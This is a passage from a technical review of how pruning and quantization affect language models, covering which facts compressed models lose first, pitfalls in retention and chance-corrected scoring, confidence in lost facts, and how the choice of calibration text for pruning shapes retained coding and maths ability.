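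The recipe seems to determine how much a network can be pruned before the damage becomes uneven, but no recipe tested prevents uneven damage at every sparsity. Iofinova and colleagues found that bias increased for some groups between 95% and 99.5% sparsity, and linked this to an increase in uncertain predictions. Average accuracy did not reveal the problem. At 99% sparsity, the networks trained to predict all 40 attributes were 91.5% accurate, compared with 90.4% before pruning.

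## Common and rare facts in compressed language models

A language model's factual knowledge has a far longer tail than any set of image classes. Many web pages name the capital of France, but only a few give the year a small museum opened. The model has to memorize that year because it can't be inferred from anything else the model has learned. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) puts the storage needed for a founding year at about nine bits, even for a model that has already learned the plausible range of dates, and cites estimates that language models can store between two and four bits of factual knowledge per weight.

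These estimates imply a limit for quantization, because a weight stored with two bits can't carry more than two bits of information. If a model held three or four bits of facts per weight, 2-bit quantization would have to erase some of those facts, whatever the rounding method. The limit doesn't determine which facts are lost, and three research groups came to different conclusions about that in 2026.

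*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu and colleagues, August) reports that compressed models keep a larger share of their accuracy on obscure subjects than on famous ones. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (Sathyanarayanan and Xu, September) reports that quantized models mostly lose facts that few other models can recall. Wang and Bagci (November) report that compressed models lose facts with rare answers first.

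### Three definitions of a rare fact

The three groups defined rarity differently and also compressed their models in different ways.

| A fact counts as rare if | Models | Compression | Facts that suffer most |
|---|---|---|---|
| few people view its subject's Wikipedia page | 3, with 8–9 billion weights | 35 settings of pruning and quantization | those about famous subjects, relative to the original accuracy |
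| no other tested model can answer it | 4, with about 2–4 billion weights | 4-bit activations | those that no other model knows |
| its answer seldom appears in text | 8, with 1.5–32 billion weights | pruning, quantization and random damage | those with rare answers |

Wu and colleagues used PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions generated from the Wikidata database. They sorted the questions by page views of the subject's Wikipedia article and divided them into three equal groups: the head (most viewed), the middle and the tail (least viewed). The original Llama model answered 26% of the questions correctly and scored about 30 points higher on the head than on the middle or the tail. After compression, retention was higher for the tail than for the head in 104 of the 105 combinations of model and compression setting.

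The gap was small at the settings people are most likely to use. With three common quantization methods at 4 bits, each group's retention stayed within 5.3 points of the overall figure. The gap was much larger with pruning that removes a fixed number of weights from every small group, such as two out of every four. With this pruning, the tail's retention was 23 to 40 points above the overall figure and the head's was 4 to 14 points below it. A second benchmark, Head-to-Tail, has 18,171 questions about films, books, academic work and general topics. On this benchmark, the tail had higher retention in only 82 of 105 combinations, and the gaps were generally smaller.

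In their main tests, Sathyanarayanan and Xu stored the input to every linear layer at four bits per value and did not quantize the weights. Before rounding, they applied a rotation that spreads unusually large values over many coordinates, because a single large value would otherwise make the rounding coarse for all the others. Each model answered 2,000 trivia and search-engine questions from memory. At well-tuned settings, perplexity rose by 6–16%, while accuracy on these questions fell by 10–23% of its original value.

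Three of the four models were six to eight times as likely to lose a fact if no other uncompressed model had answered the question correctly than if all of them had. The exception was Qwen3-1.7B, which lost 43% of the facts that only it had answered correctly and 19% of those that every model had. The 43% is very uncertain because it is based on only 18 questions.

Some of the answers that only one model got right were probably correct by chance, so Sathyanarayanan and Xu also compared questions that the original model had answered with similar probability. Within each quarter of that probability scale, the models still lost 38–56% of the facts that no other model got right, against 9–12% of those that all three got right. In a regression, each additional model that got the answer right roughly halved the odds of losing it, and the probability that the original model gave its answer added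 almost no predictive power.

When the researchers replaced the rounding errors in Llama-3.2-3B with random noise of the same average power, the noise also removed these facts first. It removed 506 of the 777 known facts, compared with 227 for the real errors, though perplexity was nearly the same (8.94 and 8.84). When they kept the size of every error and randomised only its sign, the model lost 242. So how the errors are spread over the coordinates affects how many facts a model loses.

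The details of the compression method also affect how much a model loses, as they did for pruned classifiers. In Qwen3-4B, the width of one layer input forces the standard rotation to work in separate blocks, which leaves some large values in place. Rotating the whole width together cut the loss on trivia questions from 11.2 to 6.0 points.

Wang and Bagci compressed eight chat models with Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ, and damaged them at random by adding noise to weights, zeroing weights, silencing neurons and removing layers. They increased each kind of damage in steps until most of the model's ability was gone. They defined a fact's survival as the share of damaged versions that still answer correctly, and calculated it only for facts that the original model knew. They measured frequency by counting words in Dolma, an open collection of training text with 2.6 trillion tokens.

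For capital cities, the median rank correlation between survival and how often the country and its capital appear together in text was 0.42, and it was positive in all eight models. For SciQ, a set of science questions, the correlation between survival and the frequency of the answer was 0.38. It was only 0.08 in a control task where the models looked up three-digit codes listed in the prompt, which requires no stored knowledge. The original counts wrongly included no text that mentions both Italy and Rome, or both Bulgaria and Sofia. Correcting them raised the correlation for capitals to 0.48.

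These correlations are moderate. A value of 0.42 means frequency accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the ranking, so many rare facts outlast common ones. The effect was weaker for GPTQ (0.23) than for Wanda (0.36) and SparseGPT (0.37). The survival measure also averages over all levels of damage, including levels far beyond what would be acceptable in a working model.

### Famous subjects and common answers

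Wang and Bagci argue that the August result comes from the way Wu and colleagues grouped and scored their questions. Wu and colleagues grouped them by subject, but in the capital-city data only the answer's frequency had a clear effect of its own. With the country's frequency held constant, the capital's frequency correlated with survival at 0.48 to 0.70, depending on the model. When the capital's frequency was held constant instead, the correlation between the country's frequency and survival was −0.22 to 0.18.

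They also object that retention is not measured only on facts the original model knew, so new right answers can hide the loss of old ones. An invented example with 1,000 questions in each group shows how much this can matter.

| | Head | Tail |
|---|---|---|
| Right before compression | 600 | 100 |
| Known facts lost | 150 | 40 |
| New right answers | 0 | 30 |
| Right after compression | 450 | 90 |
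| Retention | 75% | 90% |
| Known-item loss | 25% | 40% |

The tail looks safer when measured by retention, even though the model has lost 40% of the obscure facts it knew. The 30 new right answers are about 3% of the 900 questions the model originally got wrong, which is a realistic share. In Sathyanarayanan and Xu's tests, each model gained 44 to 58 right answers at its best setting. Llama-3.2-3B started with 1,223 wrong answers, so a gain in that range would be about 4%.

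But Wu and colleagues also reported a loss rate for each group, and on PopQA it was lower for the tail too. After they removed 5% of Llama's layers, the rate was 19.1% for the tail and 38–40% for the middle and the head. This answers the objection only if they divided by the number of previously correct answers, which would make the rate the known-item loss. Their text describes it that way, but their formula divides by the number of questions in the whole group.

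The text is right that the loss rates are shares of the questions Llama originally answered correctly. Llama originally answered 26% of PopQA correctly, so it can't have lost more than 26% of all the questions. Yet the reported overall losses include 35.0% for the mild layer removal and 99.4% for heavy magnitude pruning. The group figures also fit this reading. The three groups are equal in size, so if the rates were shares of all questions, the overall rate would be their plain average, about 32%. Roughly three fifths of the known facts are in the head, so weighting the groups by known facts gives about 35%, which matches the reported 35.0%.

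On PopQA, the head lost a larger share of its known facts than the tail in 93 of 105 combinations, so the objection about known facts doesn't explain that result. The objection is much stronger on Head-to-Tail. The tail had higher retention in 82 of 105 combinations, but the head lost a larger share of its known facts in only 48, so there was no consistent order on that measure. In at least 34 combinations, then, the tail looked safer by retention but not by the share of known facts lost.

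Retention also counts questions that the model got right only after compression, so it can overstate how many known facts survived. In one setting, compressing Llama with a 2-bit method called AQLM cut its accuracy on PopQA from 26.0% to 12.3%, a retention of 47%, but only 41% of the facts it had known remained. New right answers made up the difference and came to about 1.7% of all questions. If they were spread evenly over the groups, they would add about 11 points to the tail's retention and 4 to the head's. This distortion is smaller than many of the gaps that Wu and colleagues found after pruning.

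Something else must protect accuracy on rare facts in PopQA, most likely guessing. PopQA includes questions about a person's occupation or a band's genre, for example. A model that has never encountered an obscure politician can still answer "politician" and often be right. Wang and Bagci point out that groups with low accuracy contain more correct guesses like this, and that damaged models favour common answers. When a damaged model wrongly named another capital from their list, that capital was more frequent than the correct one in 62–100% of cases, depending on the model, though such swaps made up only 2–11% of all wrong answers. A default guess would therefore survive compression better than a stored fact, unless the model only narrowly preferred that guess over others.

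This explanation is plausible but untested, because Wang and Bagci did not analyse the PopQA results. A direct test would group questions of one type, such as those about occupations, by how common the answer is. Wang and Bagci's evidence against an effect of the subject comes from only 78 countries, all far better known than most of PopQA's tail, so it can't rule out an effect among people with a few page views a month.

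Two papers from October 2026 suggest that the popularity of a fact's subject can matter. Both compress only one part of a model, a set of large tables that store a vector for each short sequence of tokens. In *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), a DeepSeek model with its tables cut to 1 bit lost 6.24 points on the quarter of PopQA with the least popular subjects and 1.51 points on the most popular quarter. It must also have kept a smaller share of its original accuracy on the least popular subjects, unless the original model was at least four times as accurate on them as on the most popular. A Qwen model also lost least on the most popular quarter, but it lost less on the least popular quarter (2.95 points) than on the next one up (3.67).

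*N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026) reports that, among PopQA questions a Qwen model originally answered correctly, 2-bit tables caused fewer new errors when the subject was more popular (logistic coefficient −0.43, 95% interval −0.71 to −0.12). The subject may matter more in these models because they use the words of the question, including the subject's name, to select table entries. The finding shows that sorting a benchmark by subject doesn't always make rare facts look safe, so that grouping alone can't explain Wu and colleagues' result.

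### Why margins may set the order of loss

Wanda, GPTQ and random noise damage a model in quite different ways, so it is surprising that they remove similar things first. Wang and Bagci measured this on 16 tasks, including arithmetic, science questions and copying a word. They scored each task by its chance-corrected retention, or relative score. With an original accuracy of $a(0)$, an accuracy of $a(d)$ at damage level $d$ and a chance score of $\kappa$, this is

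$$c(d) = \frac{a(d)-\kappa}{a(0)-\kappa}$$

They then fitted a curve to the relative score of each task $t$:

$$c_t(d) \approx \exp\big(-n_t\,h(d)\big)$$

The strength of the damage, $h(d)$, is the same for every task, and the fragility $n_t$ determines how quickly each task fails. Within a model, task fragilities under two kinds of random damage had a median correlation of 0.90, and fragilities under compression had a median correlation of 0.875 with those under random damage. The choice of calibration text therefore need not have had much effect on how fragile these tasks were relative to each other, but the experiment didn't test this, because every compression method used text from C4.

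Their explanation starts from the margin, the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the strongest alternative. Suppose that a right answer has a margin $m$ and that damage adds a random error to it. Write the error as $\sigma(d)\,\xi$, where $\sigma(d)$ grows with the damage and $\xi$ is a random number whose distribution stays the same. The answer remains right as long as

$$m + \sigma(d)\,\xi > 0$$

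The chance of this depends only on the ratio of $m$ to $\sigma(d)$. Doubling both leaves it unchanged. For a task with a typical margin $\mu_t$, the relative score must therefore be some function $G$ of $\mu_t/\sigma(d)$. Setting this equal to the fitted curve gives

$$-\log G\!\left(\frac{\mu_t}{\sigma(d)}\right) = n_t\,h(d)$$

The left side depends on a ratio, while the right side is a product of one term for the task and one for the damage. Only a power law can satisfy both conditions for every task and every level of damage, so

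$$n_t \propto \mu_t^{-\beta}, \qquad h(d) \propto \sigma(d)^{\beta}$$

If the strength of the damage grows with the variance of the error, $\beta$ is 2, and halving the margin makes a task four times as fragile. Damage that leaves 90% of the relative score on one task would leave $0.9^4$, or 66%, on a task with half the margin.

The measurements roughly agree. Tasks with smaller margins failed earlier in every model, with rank correlations of 0.58 to 0.73, and the margin was a better predictor than original accuracy in six of seven models. The median estimate of $\beta$ was 1.95, close to the expected 2, but estimates for individual models ranged from 0.74 to 3.07. The researchers had already seen these data when they fitted the power law, so the close match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

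The same reasoning would explain why rare facts fail first, if rare facts have smaller margins. This explanation resembles the one for images near a classifier's decision boundary, but the evidence for it is weak at the level of individual facts. When the models had to write out the answer, a fact's margin barely predicted whether it survived compression, with correlations of 0.09 to 0.13. Frequency was a better predictor, and it still had an effect when the researchers held the margin constant.

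Part of the problem may be how they measured the margin. They compared the right answer with a few listed wrong ones, but when a model writes freely, its strongest alternative may not be on the list. When the models chose from the list, the margin did predict which SciQ answers survived, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.66. Sathyanarayanan and Xu's finding that the model's own confidence added little is also inconclusive, because they used the probability of the right answer without comparing it with the best alternative. Margins are a good explanation of why some tasks fail before others, but so far only a possible explanation of why rare facts fail before common ones.

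### Chance scores and answer formats

Studies also disagree about what compression destroys because their scores are not comparable. Suppose compression lowers a model's score from 60% to 50% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and from 60% to 45% on a test with written answers. Retention, the share of the original score that remains, is higher on the multiple-choice test, at 83% against 75%. But random guessing would score 25% on that test. The relative score, which subtracts the guessing score first, is $(50-25)/(60-25)$, or 71%. If guessing scores nothing on the written test, its relative score is still 75%, which is now the higher of the two.

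Wang and Bagci rechecked 13 published rankings of tasks by how easily they fail. In nine of them, the differences between tasks shrank, vanished or reversed after Wang and Bagci corrected for chance or compared tasks within one answer format. For example, in a study of layer pruning by Shrestha and colleagues, classification tasks seemed to retain much more of their performance than tasks in which the model writes its answer. Correcting for chance reduced the difference in retention from 0.27–0.40 to 0.06–0.25.

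The correction is harder to make for questions like PopQA's. Wang and Bagci treat the chance score for most written answers as zero. That is reasonable for a three-digit code, but less so for a question about someone's occupation, where a model that always gives the most common answer will be right fairly often. The appropriate baseline for such a question would be the accuracy of a good default guess, which would differ between types of question and possibly between popularity groups.

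The format of the answer matters even more than the correction. Wang and Bagci posed every task in four ways, asking the model to choose from a list, write the bare answer, put the answer in a JSON object (a data format with brackets and quotation marks), or write the answer twice with a comma between. Under compression, the median fragility was 1.4 times as high for the bare answer as for choosing, 2.1 times as high for JSON and 6.5 times as high for writing it twice. Damage that leaves 95% of the relative score for choosing would therefore leave about 93% for the bare answer, 90% for JSON and 72% for writing it twice.

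Most of the extra errors in the double format were failures to follow the template. At medium damage, 83% of the wrong responses broke the template, and 79% of those still contained the right answer. A strict test would count all of them as lost facts. Even when the researchers checked only whether the right answer was present, writing an answer remained more fragile than choosing it, by a factor of 1.45 under random damage.

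Rare answers failed before common ones in all three written formats, although the correlation with frequency fell from 0.40 for bare answers to 0.21 for the double format. Rarity also had the smallest effect of the three factors Wang and Bagci compared. Averaged over all the damaged versions, the share of ability a model kept differed by 0.42 between the most and least robust formats, by 0.33 between the quarters of tasks with the largest and smallest margins, and by 0.17 between the most common and rarest quarters of facts. An evaluation that tests common facts by multiple choice and rare ones in a strict template would therefore greatly exaggerate the harm to rare facts.

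### Exceptions to the shared order

The order in which tasks fail varies more between models under GPTQ than under pruning. Within a single model, the order under GPTQ correlated with the order under random damage at 0.53 to 0.90. Between models, the median correlation was 0.095 for GPTQ, compared with 0.92 for the pruning method Wanda and 0.93 for SparseGPT, another pruning method. The GPTQ figure is uncertain because it comes from only six pairs of models, but it gives no reason to expect that two models will lose the same tasks under GPTQ. This matters because quantization is widely used. A later section covers how Wang and Bagci used the shared order to forecast losses.

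Long answers are another exception. The researchers tested four models on mathematical word problems, programming, following detailed instructions and calling software functions. They had predicted that at least 75% of the 16 combinations of task and model would keep roughly the same place in the order under noise and under Wanda, but only ten (62.5%) did. In three of the four models, the word problems became more fragile under Wanda.

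A model can go wrong at many steps in a long answer, and an early mistake changes the text it continues from. The margin argument may not apply to long answers, because it treats the answer as a single choice with a single error. Format failures also made up 68% of the errors caused by damage to function calls, and in 77% of those failures the model had picked the right function and arguments.

### Confidence in lost facts

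A compressed model rarely shows any sign that it has lost a fact. Wu and colleagues measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave its own answer, adjusted for length. They used a fifth of the questions to rescale these scores, so that an answer with a confidence of 0.6 had about a 60% chance of being right, and tested on the rest. With 4-bit GPTQ, Llama's median confidence in its newly wrong PopQA answers was 0.50 for the tail, 0.56 for the middle and 0.60 for the head. Since the model answers only about a quarter of PopQA correctly, its average confidence should be about 0.25.

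These figures mean that a user can't reliably detect a lost fact by looking for low confidence. They don't prove that compression made the model overconfident, because the lost facts all come from questions that the original model got right. Those questions are easier than average and tend to draw more confident answers anyway.

Models were not consistently more confident in wrong answers about famous subjects. Across all models and settings on PopQA, median confidence in wrong answers was higher for famous subjects (the head) than for obscure ones (the tail) in 55 of 105 cases, about what chance would give. On Head-to-Tail, it was higher for the head in 78 cases. Confidence collapsed only when the model itself did, and not in every such case. With 2-bit GPTQ, Llama lost 97% of its known PopQA facts and its median confidence in lost facts fell to about 0.03, whereas with 2-bit OmniQuant that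 confidence stayed at around 0.4.

Expected calibration error, a common measure of the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, can make this look like an improvement. It fell in 100 of the 105 PopQA combinations, and some of the largest falls occurred in models that had lost nearly all their accuracy. A model that is almost always wrong and almost never confident has a very low calibration error. Wang and Bagci found that confidence falls more slowly than accuracy as damage increases, and that the wrong answers are still fluent and in the requested form.

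### Lost or misplaced knowledge

A compressed model that gives a wrong answer may still hold the relevant knowledge. *Do Compressed LLMs Forget Knowledge?* (2023) distinguishes erased knowledge, which the model would have to relearn with extra parameters, from knowledge displaced inside the model, which a suitable prompt might be enough to reach. In the paper's experiments, automatically selecting a prompt for each input recovered performance with fewer resources than retraining with extra parameters. The paper concludes that the knowledge was mostly displaced.

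A better average score doesn't show which answers the model recovered, though. A prompt can raise the score by helping the model follow the format or understand the task, without restoring access to any particular fact. Later work that tested individual facts partly supports each explanation.

Wang and Bagci's format experiment has the clearest cases of knowledge that only seemed to be lost. When a damaged model twice failed to write an answer, it still gave the right answer in the bare format 69% of the time. Multiple choice is also more robust, which may mean that a fact can become too weak for the model to write but remain strong enough for it to recognise. However, recognition needs less information. Picking one of four options takes at most two bits, compared with the nine that Li estimates for a founding year, so a model could pass the multiple-choice test after losing much of what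 it had stored.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Through a Compressed Lens*, looked for the loss inside quantized Llama and Qwen models. They scored each neuron by how much it raised the log-probability of the right answer, and used the 300th-highest score in the original model as a threshold. Fewer neurons reached that threshold after quantization, and the drop was clearest in the last layers. They interpret this as a loss of information.

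Overall accuracy fell modestly in their tests, and it tended to fall more for types of fact that the original model hadn't fully mastered. This is consistent with the idea that models lose weakly held knowledge first. But a smaller contribution from the same neurons could also mean that the model still stores the fact, but too weakly for it to outrank competing answers. The pattern also differed between models. In Llama, contributions fell in the middle and later layers but rose in the final ones, which doesn't look like simple erasure.

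Sathyanarayanan and Xu conclude that quantization removes knowledge rather than just reshuffling it, because each model lost about three times as many answers as it gained, even at its best setting. This is good evidence that quantization does more than make answers more random, but weaker evidence against displacement, because they scored each question with a single style of prompt. A fact that a different prompt would have brought back still counts as lost.

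A better test would check the same known facts in several wordings and formats, before and after compression, and count a fact as erased only if the compressed model fails every time. In all 11 cases that Wang and Bagci could test, bare answers outlasted JSON and JSON outlasted the double format, whether the answers were rare or common. An easier format should therefore recover some rare and some common facts, but it probably wouldn't close the gap between them.

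## Calibration text for pruning language models

Wang and Bagci used only C4 as calibration text. Xu and colleagues kept the pruning methods fixed and varied the calibration text. They pruned LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with text from 15 public collections and from several mixtures of them, always using 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens. They removed 30% to 60% of the weights and did not retrain the models.

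They tested four kinds of ability. "General" covers trivia questions and predicting the last word of a passage, and "commonsense" covers multiple-choice questions about everyday physics and school science. The code tests ask for short Python programs, and the maths tests range from school word problems to harder ones. Each score $S$ is the average retention on the tests of that kind, and the total gives the four equal weight:

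$$S_{\text{total}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(S_{\text{general}} + S_{\text{commonsense}} + S_{\text{code}} + S_{\text{maths}}\right)$$

### Web text and the loss of coding ability

The differences were largest when SparseGPT removed 60% of the weights. For LLaMA, the retention scores were:

| Calibration text | General | Commonsense | Code | Maths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 60.7% | 84.4% | 0.4% | 14.5% | 40.0% |
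| Wikipedia | 56.4% | 82.0% | 7.1% | 18.6% | 41.0% |
| MetaMath (worked maths problems) | 46.2% | 81.8% | 19.9% | 52.2% | 50.0% |
| Equal mixture of four kinds | 59.7% | 85.3% | 52.3% | 37.8% | 58.8% |

When calibrated on C4, the pruned model could hardly write a working program. When calibrated on an equal mixture of general, commonsense, code and maths text, it kept about half of its coding ability and lost only one more point of general ability than with C4. The mixture contained just 32 sequences of general text, so the other 96 sequences of C4 had done very little to preserve general ability. MetaMath had the highest total of the 15 single collections, but it was the worst of the four texts in the table for general ability.

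The commonsense column makes the model look more robust than it is, because guessing would get about 37.5% of those questions right (one of the two tests offers two answers and the other usually offers four). Subtracting the guessing score reduces the retention with C4 from 84% to about 71%. Guessing doesn't affect the comparison between calibration texts on the code tests, where it would score zero.

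These models trained on a great deal of code and maths, so neither is a rare behaviour for them. Both are scarce in C4, however, in the case of code because of C4's cleaning rules. The experiment therefore gives direct evidence about what happens to a skill that the calibration text omits, but only indirect evidence about rare behaviours. A small calibration sample is likely to miss a rare behaviour too, and pruning might damage it in the same way. The tests did not compare rare and common items within a skill, such as programs in an obscure language and programs in Python.

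Calibration text on other subjects can also partly protect a skill. When Xu and colleagues replaced the code in the mixture with more of the other three kinds of text, LLaMA's code retention fell from 52.3% to 19.9%, still far above the 0.4% with C4. Maths text probably accounts for much of the gain over C4, since MetaMath alone also gave 19.9%.

The pattern also appeared in a much larger model, LLaMA-3.1-70B, which kept 30.2% of its coding ability with C4 and 68.5% with the mixture. On a second set of tests, the 8B model kept 6.8% of its coding ability with C4 and 56.8% with the mixture. Xu and colleagues present these tests as new to the model, but the code tests, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, largely reuse problems from the original tests and check the answers more strictly. The second set of results therefore confirms the loss but doesn't show that the benefit extends to a different kind of programming.

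### Two ways an average hides the loss

An average score doesn't reflect the loss of a skill that none of its tests measure. At 60% sparsity, Xu and colleagues compared four calibration texts: C4, MetaMath, the mixture and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They averaged accuracy on the two commonsense tests alone, and the four averages were within 2.85 points of each other. A developer who looked only at these tests would conclude that the choice of text hardly matters, although it changed code retention by 51.9 points.

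Adding tests for the missing skills doesn't fully solve the problem, because gains and losses can cancel. This happened when Wanda removed 60% of LLaMA's weights:

| Calibration text | General | Commonsense | Code | Maths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 41.7% | 80.6% | 1.3% | 12.4% | 34.0% |
| GSM8K | 34.5% | 78.5% | 8.4% | 18.0% | 34.9% |
| Change, in points | −7.2 | −2.1 | +7.1 | +5.7 | +0.9 |

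Switching the calibration text from C4 to GSM8K changed three of the four scores by more than five points but the total by less than one. The total here includes the code tests, so the change is visible only in the separate scores.

*Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025) covers a wider range of tasks and also reports uneven effects. In its tests, accuracy on judging sentiment and on some science questions varied considerably with the calibration text, whereas accuracy on recognising paraphrases was fairly stable. An average over all these tasks would understate how much the calibration text affects the more sensitive ones.

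### Heavier pruning and the choice of method

The mixture's advantage over C4 generally grew as the researchers removed more weights. The table shows the difference in total retention, in points.

| Weights removed | LLaMA, SparseGPT | LLaMA, Wanda | Qwen, SparseGPT | Qwen, Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.6 | 0.5 | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| 40% | 9.6 | 0.2 | 5.1 | 11.5 |
| 50% | 17.2 | 4.8 | 12.1 | 6.5 |
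| 60% | 18.8 | 3.8 | 23.9 | 13.9 |

The calibration text mattered less with Wanda than with SparseGPT. At 60% sparsity, LLaMA's totals under Wanda ranged from 34.0% with C4 to 38.4% with the best text, a spread of 4.4 points compared with 18.8 under SparseGPT. The mixture also helped SparseGPT far more at 50% sparsity, where both methods left LLaMA with about the same total when they used C4 (61% for Wanda and 62% for SparseGPT). This suggests that greater damage from Wanda doesn't fully explain why the text mattered less.

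Xu and colleagues suggest that SparseGPT is more sensitive to the calibration text than Wanda because it uses the text both to choose which weights to remove and to correct the ones that remain. Wanda uses it only to choose which weights to remove. They say the difference in scores doesn't prove this explanation.

Another pattern in their results supports the explanation. With C4, SparseGPT preserved more general ability than Wanda in all three models, but less coding ability:

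| Model, 60% of weights removed using C4 | General: SparseGPT | General: Wanda | Code: SparseGPT | Code: Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 60.7% | 41.7% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.8% | 63.9% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 80.2% | 76.3% | 30.2% | 37.9% |

This is consistent with the correction step fitting the remaining weights to web text and making them worse at everything else. But the two methods also remove different weights, which could produce the same pattern. A direct test would use one text to choose which weights to remove and another to correct the rest.

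### Why earlier studies found smaller differences

The first large study of the question found much smaller effects. In *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*, Williams and Aletras (2023) compressed nine language models with four methods, using ten separate samples of calibration text from each of five sources. The largest difference in average accuracy between two sources was 3.6 points, for a pruned version of the chat model Vicuna-7B. They called the variation substantial because developers had assumed that the text made almost no difference. Xu and colleagues cite the same results as evidence of a modest effect.

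Xu and colleagues point out that the earlier work pruned at most 50% of the weights, but this probably explains little of the disagreement, because the two studies examined similarly heavy damage. Williams and Aletras removed two weights from every group of four, a pattern that runs faster on graphics processors but restricts which weights can be removed. In Xu and colleagues' own tests with Wanda and C4, this pattern reduced LLaMA's total retention to 33.8%, about the same as removing 60% of the weights without that restriction (34.0%). Removing 50% without the restriction left 61.2%.

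The tests and the texts differed much more. Williams and Aletras mostly measured commonsense reasoning and included no tests of code or maths. Their five sources of calibration text were mainly English prose: news articles, Wikipedia, two collections of web pages, and a broad mixture called RedPajama that includes some code. Xu and colleagues' commonsense scores would have given a similar impression. The models also differed, and older ones had less coding ability to lose.

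Even so, the averages seemed to hide some variation. When Williams and Aletras calibrated Vicuna-7B with ten different samples of news articles, perplexity barely changed (12.72, with a standard deviation of 0.18), but accuracy on a set of yes/no questions ranged from 57.0% to 71.6%.

Bandari, Yin and colleagues (2024) included arithmetic in their study, *Is C4 Dataset Optimal for Pruning?* They pruned 50% of the weights of Llama 2-Chat 7B and averaged accuracy over nine tests, on which the original model scored 45.4%. With Wanda, the average was 36.6% when the calibration text came from C4 and 38.2% when it came from the Pile, a collection that mixes web pages with books, papers and code. With SparseGPT, the averages for four general collections were less than a point apart.

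They also found that calibration text from a task was often not the best choice for preserving that task. For example, calibrating on SVAMP, a set of simple maths word problems, gave the highest average, but calibrating on the Pile gave slightly better accuracy on SVAMP itself. This seems to contradict the later finding that maths text protects maths ability.

Differences in the tests account for much of the contradiction. The original Llama 2-Chat model got only 5.8% of GSM8K right, so it had almost no multi-step maths ability to protect, and none of the tests involved code. The comparison of task texts also used Wanda, which later proved the less sensitive method. The choice of text still affected simpler arithmetic. SVAMP accuracy was 21.0% after calibration with text about whether one sentence implies another, 28.7% with GSM8K problems followed by their answers, and 30.7% when those answers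 included worked steps.

The calibration text can't be arbitrary, though. When Bandari and colleagues calibrated Wanda with random letters and digits, average accuracy fell to 27.8%. It fell to 22.4% when they used only ellipses.

*ARMOR* (2025), a paper on a newer pruning method, reports that the choice of calibration text made almost no difference. It explicitly limits this conclusion to text that represents the model's training data. The paper compared two very similar general collections and measured only perplexity on ordinary prose, so it couldn't have detected the loss of coding ability that Xu and colleagues found.

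### Text that matches a skill

He, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation*, tested performance on code and maths at moderate sparsity. They used SparseGPT to remove half the weights of a Llama 3 chat model, calibrating the pruning with text about one subject at a time. The table shows accuracy.

| Calibration text | Commonsense | Maths | Code |
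|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 41.9% | 19.2% | 15.3% |
| Commonsense questions | 45.2% | 17.5% | 13.8% |
| Maths questions | 39.6% | 23.6% | 14.2% |
| Questions about code | 39.0% | 16.8% | 19.3% |

Compared with WikiText, each specialised text improved its own skill and worsened the other two. The same happened with Qwen2.5-7B and with Wanda. Skills therefore trade off against each other at 50% sparsity, though here the effect was a few points of accuracy and the pruned models were already weak.

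Maths text helped considerably to preserve coding ability in Xu and colleagues' tests but slightly harmed it in these tests. The two studies used different maths collections, and neither investigated which properties of the collections mattered.

C4 is not unusually bad at preserving code for a collection of prose. He and colleagues recommend it for that purpose, which looks odd beside a code retention of 0.4%, but they were comparing it with two other general collections. In their pruning tests on Llama, the three were within 0.6 points of each other on code. Xu and colleagues found C4 and WikiText almost equal at 40% sparsity, with code retention of about 72% for both, whereas a set of Python exercises gave 91%.

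He and colleagues also developed COLA, a procedure for choosing individual passages. It runs a large pool of candidates through the original model and records the activations in every layer. It then shortens these lists of numbers with a random projection, groups similar passages into one cluster for each place in the calibration set, and takes the passage nearest each cluster's centre. A small cluster of unusual passages therefore gets one place, the same as a large cluster, whereas a random sample would tend to draw more from the large one. This could help preserve rare behaviours, but only if the pool contains examples of them and the clustering separates those examples from the rest.

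The gains were small for a model intended for general use. Llama pruned with SparseGPT scored 44.2% on commonsense, 20.1% on maths and 16.1% on code when calibrated with COLA, compared with 42.7%, 19.6% and 15.9% when calibrated with random passages from C4. Simply using questions about code added 3.4 points on code, but careful selection added only 0.3, possibly because the three collections that He and colleagues suggest for general use are mostly prose.

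### Text written by the model itself

Developers often release a model's weights without its training data, so outsiders cannot take calibration text from that data. One alternative is to have the model generate the text. *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning* (Williams, Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2024) describes a method called Self-Cal, which gives the model only the token that marks the beginning of a text and lets it continue. The output should roughly match the mixture of material the model was trained on.

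Self-Cal and C4 led to about the same average accuracy on a set of mostly commonsense tests. With SparseGPT, Self-Cal was better for two of the five models. The largest gain was for Phi-2 (56.4% compared with 54.3%), whose developers had trained it on a large amount of artificial text unlike C4. For Llama 3.1 8B, Self-Cal was one percentage point worse than C4.

Xu and colleagues also tested Self-Cal on code, where it did far better than C4. At 60% sparsity, the same Llama model kept 26.4% of its coding ability with Self-Cal and 0.4% with C4, probably because a model trained on code sometimes writes code unprompted. *Rethinking Pruning Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier paper that used self-generated text, describes this tendency as a possible drawback, because programs might be poor calibration data for tests of English.

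With free generation, a kind of text that the model rarely writes will still usually be missing from 128 sequences. Xu and colleagues' own method, IGSP, instead prompts the model for 32 sequences of each of the four kinds, for example by requesting a Python function. It then keeps only sequences whose perplexity under the original model is typical of that kind of text (2 to 4 for maths and 5 to 12 for general text), and favours those with new four-word phrases to avoid repetition.

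Removing parts of the method shows what each contributes. These are LLaMA's total retention scores with SparseGPT at 60% sparsity:

| Calibration text | Total retention |
|---|---|
| Self-Cal | 46.7% |
| SGS (self-generated text, filtered but not divided by skill) | 44.3% |
| IGSP without the division into four skills | 44.8% |
| IGSP without either filter | 49.2% |
| IGSP without the perplexity ranges | 50.4% |
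| IGSP without the repetition filter | 51.5% |
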